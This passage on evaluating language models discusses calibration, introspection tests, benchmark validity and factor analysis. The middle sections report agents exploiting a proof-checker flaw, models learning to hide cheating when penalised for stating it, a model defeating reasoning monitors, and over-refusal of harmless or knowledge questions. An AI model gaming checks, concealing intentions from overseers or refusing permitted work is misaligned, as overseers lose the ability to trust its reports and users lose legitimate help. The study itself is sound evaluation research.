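A stated confidence is more informative than an abstention, which shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. Stated confidences should be both calibrated and discriminating. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

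A common way to score confidence is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated confidence $r$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $r$, so the loss is lowest when the model reports $r = q$. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this in training, combining correctness and the Brier loss in the reward to encourage the model to report its confidence honestly.

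A model can be well calibrated even when it relies on a shortcut. The program that always picks the longest option was right on 90% of the reading test. If it attaches 90% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on that test, with an average Brier loss of 0.09, even though it doesn't read the text. On items whose longest option is wrong, its loss is 0.81. Good calibration on a familiar kind of item is evidence that the model's confidence matches its success rate on such items, but not evidence of how it succeeds.

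### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Confidence can separate the target ability from a shortcut on the same kind of question only if it depends on how the model reached its answer. Research on whether models have this kind of self-knowledge has had mixed results.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a design from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a simulated teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate.

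A model could also skip questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how well a model's earlier correctness on each question predicted its decision to answer, after controlling for surface features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. This partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. For models that make their probabilities over the answer options available, Ackerman also tested the spread of those probabilities as a predictor, since it is a more direct sign of uncertainty. The correlation then reached almost 0.5 in the best case. Newer models generally did better.

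These figures reflect both self-knowledge and willingness to delegate. Some models, especially OpenAI's, rarely passed a question to their teammate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. In signal-detection terms, such a model may have useful sensitivity but a badly placed criterion. Its uncertainty may also have changed between tests, because when models chose to answer a question themselves, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given before the game.

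In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has already answered, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong (which may be untrue). To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Models also change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a control in which they were told only that the response had been lost. A model that changes 30% of its answers in the control and 65% in the game has achieved half of the possible increase. Several models changed more answers in the game, but some of them may have been choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. According to Ackerman's 2026 presentation of the work, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that these alternatives failed to explain on both question sets.

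### A second model as a control

Another way to test self-knowledge is to check whether a different model can make the same prediction as accurately. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after training on the same facts about Llama. The approach failed on harder cases, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

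The advantage might come from similarity, since GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways and any of them could make Llama harder for it to predict. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by testing 21 open models, including copies that differed only in their random seed. They gave each model pairs of sentences and measured its grammatical knowledge both from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences and from its answers to questions about which sentence was better English.

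The models' answers and their probabilities were both fairly accurate, yet they agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical copy with a different seed, so the answers probably draw on knowledge the models share rather than on special access to one model's internal state.

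In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, on tasks such as predicting a later word of their own response ($p = 0.021$). But the comparison models weren't near-identical copies, so similarity could again explain the gap.

They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. They report that its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, and they interpret this as latent access to its later behaviour. The request may also have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one without any self-prediction. In another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that the request spread attention over more of the text, which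 is consistent with both explanations.

### Passing the test from the prompt alone

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel examined two tests that seemed to leave less room for such explanations. In one, researchers measure a model's internal activity for each sentence in a set and turn the measurement into a label. They then show the model some of the labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Success looks like self-monitoring because the labels come from the model's own activity.

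In one version, the labels largely tracked whether a sentence described an ethical violation, which the model could judge by reading the sentence. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to define the internal measurement, which broke the link with meaning but still gave a well-defined measurement of the model's activity. Accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. In a version without ethical labels, a simple classifier given only the initial representation of the words did about as well as the model.

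The other test adds a pattern associated with some concept directly to a model's activity and checks whether the model detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added a condition that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B also reported injected thoughts in this condition. When it had to choose between a changed prompt, changed activity and no change, its accuracy was near chance. It seems to have detected something odd without being able to identify the source.

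Reports can also understate what a model detects. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Macar and others on Gemma-3-27B, in which adding one general-purpose pattern to the model's activity improved detection reports by about 75% while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. The model had apparently been detecting more than it reported, as happens with a strict criterion.

Singh and colleagues argue that no behavioural test could establish introspection in the strong sense of a separate process that monitors the model's other processes. Interpreting a benchmark score doesn't require introspection in that sense. Confidence based only on how the question looks is useful if it flags likely errors, but it can't distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that used a shortcut, because both saw the same question. The prompt-only control is the right one for that purpose,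 and current self-reports haven't clearly passed it.

### Records of how the answer came about

Software that runs an AI agent can log every search, file and command, so evaluators don't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Suppose a research assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The log shows that it opened a page containing the answer for 50 questions, and it got 48 of those right. It found nothing relevant for the other 50 but still got 32 right, from memory or by guessing. If the target ability is finding information, the 80% score overstates it. An evaluator could also change the relevant fact on a page, since an assistant that opens the page but answers from memory will give the old answer.

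Logs can also show a change of method that doesn't affect accuracy, as when exploratory probes disappeared in the feature-finding experiment described earlier. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) audits a search agent's behaviour as well as its accuracy. The failures in the book include an agent that spammed its tools when no reward addressed how it behaved, and a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

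An experiment at Google DeepMind with 100 Gemini agents and 71 mathematical problems showed a clear difference between score and method. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked proofs and shared it, and over the next 27 minutes the program began accepting proofs of the remaining problems. If it had accepted a proof of every problem, the score would have been 100%, even though the agents had properly solved only 52%. According to the logs, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw from the start, 5% resisted at first and then gave in, and 62% never noticed it. About a quarter declined to use it, and some of those reported the agents that did, as Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026)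 also describes.

A model's written reasoning resembles such a log, but the model writes it itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and counted how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages are therefore better evidence that the written reasoning is incomplete than that it is false.

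Extra text can make a monitor less accurate. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the records of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led it to dismiss justified suspicions. Other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps, so the result may be specific to this pair of models or this task.

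We also can't tell from the miss rate alone what changed. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of innocent records when it saw only the actions, its $d'$ was 2.16. If it wrongly flagged only 1.4% when it also saw the reasoning, its $d'$ was still 2.16, and the reasoning only made it more reluctant to flag records. A developer could restore the hit rate by telling it to flag records more readily. If the false-alarm rate instead stayed at 10%, the monitor became worse at recognising violations.

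### When the channel itself earns reward

A record of a model's shortcuts stays informative only while the record itself isn't used in training. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of an unreleased model while it trained on coding tasks. The unreleased model sometimes cheated, and often said so openly beforehand. When the researchers penalised it for such statements, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Counting only the open statements would have overstated the improvement.

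Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut leads to Goodhart's law again, because the objective again fails to determine which behavior the model learns. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer using the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it. The second will often be easier to learn, because the shortcut still earns reward for the answer.

Rewards don't make every kind of report unreliable in this way. The Brier loss compares a model's stated confidence with whether the answer was right, so it penalizes false reports. A penalty on mentions, however, applies whether or not they are true. Developers rarely have an independent record of what influenced an answer unless they planted the influence themselves.

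Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reports training a model to acknowledge when a planted cue had influenced its answer. This training raised the rate of acknowledgement from 8% to 42%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 94%. After reinforcement learning, the rate was only 10% for a model without the preparatory training, and 1% for one whose preparatory training was meant to make it resist the cues. Reinforcement learning presumably strengthened whatever the model wrote before earning a reward, including the acknowledgement. The method makes shortcuts easier to detect but doesn't stop the model from taking them.

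Whether a model can hide a shortcut also depends on how well it can control its written reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study that gave more than 13 models instructions such as avoiding a certain word while reasoning. They complied between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% for the same kind of instruction about their final answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced control over reasoning more than tenfold. These reassuring results are no longer a safe guide to the newest models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, although this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

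Google's policy, which Mowshowitz quotes, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the written reasoning remains useful for spotting misbehaviour. It does use what the monitors find to harden its training environments. In the DeepMind experiment, this would mean repairing the proof checker instead of penalising agents for discussing the flaw. A repair removes the reward for the shortcut and gives the model no reason to write about it differently. Some pressure may remain, because developers who keep the runs that look cleanest to a monitor also select for runs whose shortcuts the monitor can't detect.

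## Comparing benchmarks that share a concept with benchmarks that share a format

A model that has learned to exploit clues in the answer options will gain points on any multiple-choice test, whether the subject is law or chemistry. Scores on two such tests can therefore agree because the tests share a format, even if they measure different abilities. Psychologists call this a method effect. Researchers can detect it by comparing several benchmarks, but not from one benchmark in a single format.

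Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a method for that comparison. They called every test a "trait-method unit" because it combines the attribute of interest with a procedure that could also measure other attributes. They asked for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same attribute by different methods. Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't agree too closely with tests meant to measure different attributes.

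### Two abilities in two formats

Suppose an evaluator gives many models four tests, covering reasoning and knowledge in both multiple-choice and free-response form. The table shows invented correlations between the scores, with each test's reliability in parentheses.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Knowledge, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
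| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

Tests of the same ability in different formats correlate at 0.70, and these correlations should be high. Tests that share neither ability nor format correlate at 0.35. These correlations should be the lowest, but they needn't be zero, because models that reason well may also know more. The two pairs of tests that share only a format correlate at 0.45, and they should also correlate well below 0.70.

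These numbers come from a simple model in which independent contributions from ability, format and chance add up to the score. The correlation between two tests is then

$$r = a\rho + m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{same format}]$$

where $a$ is the share of the score variance due to ability, $m$ is the share due to format, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two abilities, which is 1 if the tests measure the same one. The table uses $a = 0.7$, $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

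With $a = 0.3$ and $m = 0.5$, tests of the same ability in different formats correlate at only 0.30, while tests of different abilities in the same format correlate at 0.65. Tests that share neither correlate at 0.15. The gap between 0.65 and 0.15 shows the method effect, because both figures compare reasoning with knowledge and differ only in whether the tests share a format. The reliabilities are still 0.80. An evaluator who had only the multiple-choice tests would probably conclude from the 0.65 that reasoning and knowledge were closely related.

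Campbell and Fiske found strong method effects in much of the published data they re-examined. In one study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, which is about as high as the wheel's reliability. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured with a different apparatus.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 test safety concepts such as refusal and bias. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on what its creators said it measured. They used Spearman correlations to compare how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

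The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks, after eight were dropped. On four of the eight, the best model led the median one by less than 5% of the possible score range, so the ranking of models meant little. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

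Rankings use only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual items on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. They used a simple item response model, in which the chance that model $m$ gets item $i$ right depends on the gap between the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$\Pr[\text{right}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Desai and colleagues compared two ways of predicting models' results on each pair of benchmarks. One gave each model a single ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the results and measured how well each version predicted them using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely raise the AUC, one ability describes the pair about as well as two.

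### Labels that agree too little or too much

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models much more consistently than safety benchmarks with the same label, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Many pairs of benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. The item-level results are consistent with this, since using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks.

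Among capability benchmarks, the problem was that scores did not discriminate between labels. Excluding summarisation, pairs with different labels correlated as strongly on average as pairs with the same label. Modelling each benchmark in a pair with its own ability, rather than a shared one, raised the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for one of each. Separating abilities therefore improved the fit slightly less for a mixed pair than for two reasoning benchmarks.

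A test of "social intelligence" failed in the same way in the 1930s. Campbell and Fiske report that three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than with subtests of ordinary mental alertness. The data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate attribute.

The way Desai and colleagues ran their tests weakens the case against separate reasoning and knowledge abilities in language models. They limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, and of the reasoning benchmarks they kept, only GSM8K had a prompt that asked for a worked solution. Most of the reasoning scores may therefore reflect what a model could answer immediately. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might separate more clearly if models had room to write out their reasoning.

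### Does format matter more than the concept?

To test for method effects, Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that a program compares with a reference, and free responses that a language model judges. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether they shared a concept label and whether they shared a format. A shared format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-response refusal tests.

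When they reduced format to whether a language model judged the responses, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared. This result is harder to interpret because nine of the ten refusal benchmarks have such a judge and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks does, so sharing a format in this sense is almost the same as sharing a concept. The two codings differ for only 35 of the 190 pairs. SGBench-mcq accounts for 19 of these, and the other 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, which may correlate because the abilities are related.

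Desai and colleagues also replaced their default judge with another language model on the four test suites that both had scored, and the main results barely changed. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation, but both judges could still share a bias.

Bias benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed much more closely than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. This may be due to the format or to the definition of bias, since each benchmark applies its own definition to both gender and race.

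### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning benchmark

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and both lower its accuracy.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The second correlation was easy to exceed because the bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another. But the same test can support a benchmark's original label. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other tests of that behaviour than with any of the three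 capabilities Desai and colleagues tried.

The direction of the errors would help separate bias from bad reasoning. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 such questions right, but one chooses the stereotyped person in all 20 of its errors and the other in 10. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first shows a bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. Desai and colleagues list BBQ-accuracy as the only bias benchmark used in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

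They also found reason to doubt the label of DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and penalises differences between groups. Its results correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than with other bias benchmarks. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse fairness score.

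### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks score models on how often they decline harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks score them on how often they answer harmless ones. The average correlation between the two was −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Treating them as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062, a larger gain than for any other pair of labels.

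This is good evidence that one score can't replace the other. A shared format can't explain the result, because three of the test suites supply both kinds of score, and a method effect would normally push those scores in the same direction.

If models that score higher on refusing harmful requests score lower on answering harmless ones, that is weaker evidence for two separate attributes than it may appear. In signal-detection terms, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Suppose two models have the same sensitivity, $d' = 2$, but different criteria, or thresholds for refusing. The model with a criterion of −0.5 refuses 93% of harmful requests and answers 69% of harmless ones. The model with a criterion of +0.5 refuses 69% and answers 93%. The two scores move in opposite directions even though the models differ only in how readily they refuse.

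The item-level result has the same weakness. In the single-ability version, more ability always means a higher chance of success, so it can't fit two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues therefore reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks. If they left the refusal and over-refusal scores unreversed, a single tendency to refuse could account for much of the 0.062.

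Caution can also lower a score that is meant to measure knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model's accuracy couldn't have exceeded 33.4%, regardless of its knowledge.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

When two measures of the same attribute disagree, Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations: neither measures it, only one does, or the attribute isn't a single thing. The third is plausible for safety, because a model may refuse a direct request for dangerous instructions and still comply when the request is part of a story. Some useful scores also combine parts that needn't correlate. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health, so they don't treat weak agreement as proof of a badly built benchmark.

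Strong agreement is ambiguous too, because something other than a shared ability, such as model size, can raise both scores. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark correlations are often proxies for size. If size correlates 0.8 with each of two scores and nothing else connects them, the scores will still correlate 0.64. Size may partly explain why a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Desai and colleagues did not remove such a factor from their comparisons, which they name as a limitation.

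Training recipes could have the same effect. A developer who adds both textbooks and worked maths problems to the training data will probably raise knowledge and reasoning scores together. The two scores would then be highly correlated across models, even if different training could raise one without the other. Similarly, the geometry training described earlier raised benchmark accuracy but hardly helped the model find a named point.

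The models are also not fully independent of one another. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated uncertainty. But they counted 31 families from 15 developers, treating Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, for example, as separate families. Models from one developer probably share data and methods across generations, so the reported intervals may be too narrow. The findings don't depend on the oldest models, though. Eight of the nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the ninth was in the same direction in both groups.

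### A crossed design

The main weakness is that nobody built these 48 benchmarks to be compared. In a crossed design, every ability appears in every format. An evaluator could write one large pool of reasoning questions and another of knowledge questions, then randomly assign each question to only one format (multiple choice, free response with a reference answer, or free response with a judge). If a question appeared in two formats, a model that had memorized it might do well on both versions, which would look like convergent validity.

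The abilities should include at least two that theory expects to be unrelated, as Campbell and Fiske advised, so that a high correlation between them suggests an effect of the test method. The evaluator could separate ability from model size and training recipe by training copies of one model on different data and with different rewards. Once the individual scores are precise, adding models improves the estimate of the correlation more than adding questions does. With 53 independent models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.68, and with 200 the interval is about 0.39 to 0.60.

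Some questions can't be asked in both formats because they make sense only with their answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which poses the same questions in both formats, kept only 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro after filtering out unsuitable ones. A crossed design would therefore provide little evidence about questions such as "Which of these is false?"

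Most studies so far have compared formats for one attribute at a time, and their results differ. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that model rankings changed when MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, switched from multiple choice to free-form answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered 150 news questions in both formats. The gap between formats ranged from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking stayed the same. Six models can easily differ enough in accuracy that a format effect of this size doesn't change their order.

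*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six medical cases, each in multiple-choice and free-response form. The verdict changed between pass and fail in 16 of the 42 model-case pairs, with ten changes favouring free response and six favouring multiple choice. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can also change its answer when the format stays the same. But chance is a poor explanation for the results on one case about the neck, which only one model passed in multiple-choice form and all seven passed in free response.

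Format also affects measures of behaviour. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a colour, and measured how unusual their choices were. Rankings based on one-word answers and on free replies had a correlation of 0.58. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. Such a shift affects comparisons between models only if it is larger for some models than for others.

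Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, came closer to a crossed design by measuring five traits in several ways. The traits included verbosity and guardedness (a tendency to be cautious and refuse). Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered questionnaires about themselves and responded to ordinary requests. 151 people and three language-model judges rated their responses to the requests for all five traits.

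The questionnaires were highly reliable, with coefficients of at least 0.93, but they failed the test of convergence. Human and judge ratings of the same trait correlated 0.51 on average, while self-reports correlated only 0.09 with human ratings. For guardedness, the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14, so unreliable ratings can't explain the lack of agreement. Dropping any one developer's models didn't change the conclusions.

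The choice of methods mattered for responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who used only the language-model judges would have thought the questionnaire worked. Contreras calls this result suggestive because it rests on 25 models and one uncorrected test. The study also concerns styles of behaviour, so it can't settle whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct. Some of the agreement between people and the judges arises because both rated responses from the same set.

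*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models, but it wouldn't fill this gap. The framework excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code. It also measures each trait with its own methods (paraphrasing, for example, appears only under instability), but detecting a method effect requires using one method for several traits.

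Even complete crossed data would be hard to analyse with the usual statistical models. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's logic, which has a separate factor for every trait and every method, often produces no solution or impossible ones such as negative variances, even with simulated data that fit its assumptions. They recommend estimating the correlations with a correction for measurement error, then formally testing whether same-trait correlations exceed the others. Their demonstration used 18,047 people, far more than the number of language models anyone could treat as independent.

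Marsh and colleagues also warn against treating every difference between methods as error. A free-response question requires a model to produce an answer, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to recognise one. Producing the answer is part of the target ability for a model that will write legal advice, so averaging the two formats to cancel out a "method effect" would make the score less valid.

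## Whether one general ability makes a single score good enough

A crossed design takes a lot of work and may be unnecessary if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If one score predicts most of the others this well, it is useful whatever it measures, because many users only want to know how a model will do on other tasks.

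Some of the best evidence that a model's benchmark scores can be predicted from other scores comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores, and estimated them from the remaining scores. The median error was 4.6 points. With a five-point margin, the estimates preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings of models. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores. The median error rose only slightly, to 4.83 points.

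Their method describes each model by two numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses only one, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A curve for each benchmark converts the index into an expected score. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, which is high partly because the index includes those benchmarks.

### What a common factor is

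Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved quantities called factors. The basic model is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ lists one model's standardised scores on the benchmarks, $f$ its values on the factors, and $e$ the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which say how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the factor explains 65% of the variance, which is the average squared loading. Researchers start from the observed correlations and look for loadings that reproduce them.

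In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in the scores of 29 language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. The planned statistical model, with four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory under one general factor, produced impossible negative variances. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

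In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most between models. Across 77 models, the first component explained about 80% of the variance in scores on seven benchmarks. Their "observational scaling laws" used three components to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks.

Later studies also found few factors but interpreted them differently. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor as a sign that current benchmarks are too alike. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found several skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and proposes replacing the single score with them. The number of factors depends partly on the tests, because no analysis can find an ability that no test measures. The *ADELE technical blog* cites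 the disagreement between Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac as an example of what happens when studies don't meet such preconditions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90% of the differences between models. They calculated this figure from small complete sections of their table, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13, because 77% of the table is empty. Their predictions of hidden scores are stronger evidence than this figure.

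### Different factors with the same fit

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine what the factors are. For any rotation $R$, a matrix with $RR^\top = I$,

$$Lf = (LR)(R^\top f)$$

so rotated loadings and rotated factors predict exactly the same scores. Suppose an evaluator has several reasoning tests and several knowledge tests. The table gives two descriptions of the same data, each with two uncorrelated factors.

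| | First description: general ability | First description: leaning | Second description: reasoning | Second description: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tests | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge tests | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

Under both descriptions, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.74 and two tests of different kinds at 0.24, so the data can't support one over the other. In the first description, every test depends mainly on general ability, which accounts for 66% of the variance that the factors explain. In the second, there is no general ability, and the two factors each account for half of that variance.

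Principal component analysis always puts the direction with the most variance first, which tends to produce a general component when all the correlations are positive. In the data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, every benchmark has a positive loading on the first factor. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web search. Rotating the two factors would leave every prediction unchanged, so accurate predictions aren't evidence that the first factor is a real ability.

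### Old models and new models

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations, citing a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests will rank those two models in the same order.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in scores, or 77% after he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time. These trends therefore account for part of the general factor, but a large factor remains.

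Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four later models, which included the first reasoning models. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. He also finds that after he removes the first component from the five-benchmark data, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But this average is little evidence of specialisation. When five benchmarks load equally on a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to zero, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25.

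### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns sees general factors as proxies for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on this dominant factor.

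His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the factors:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad x' = Lf + e$$

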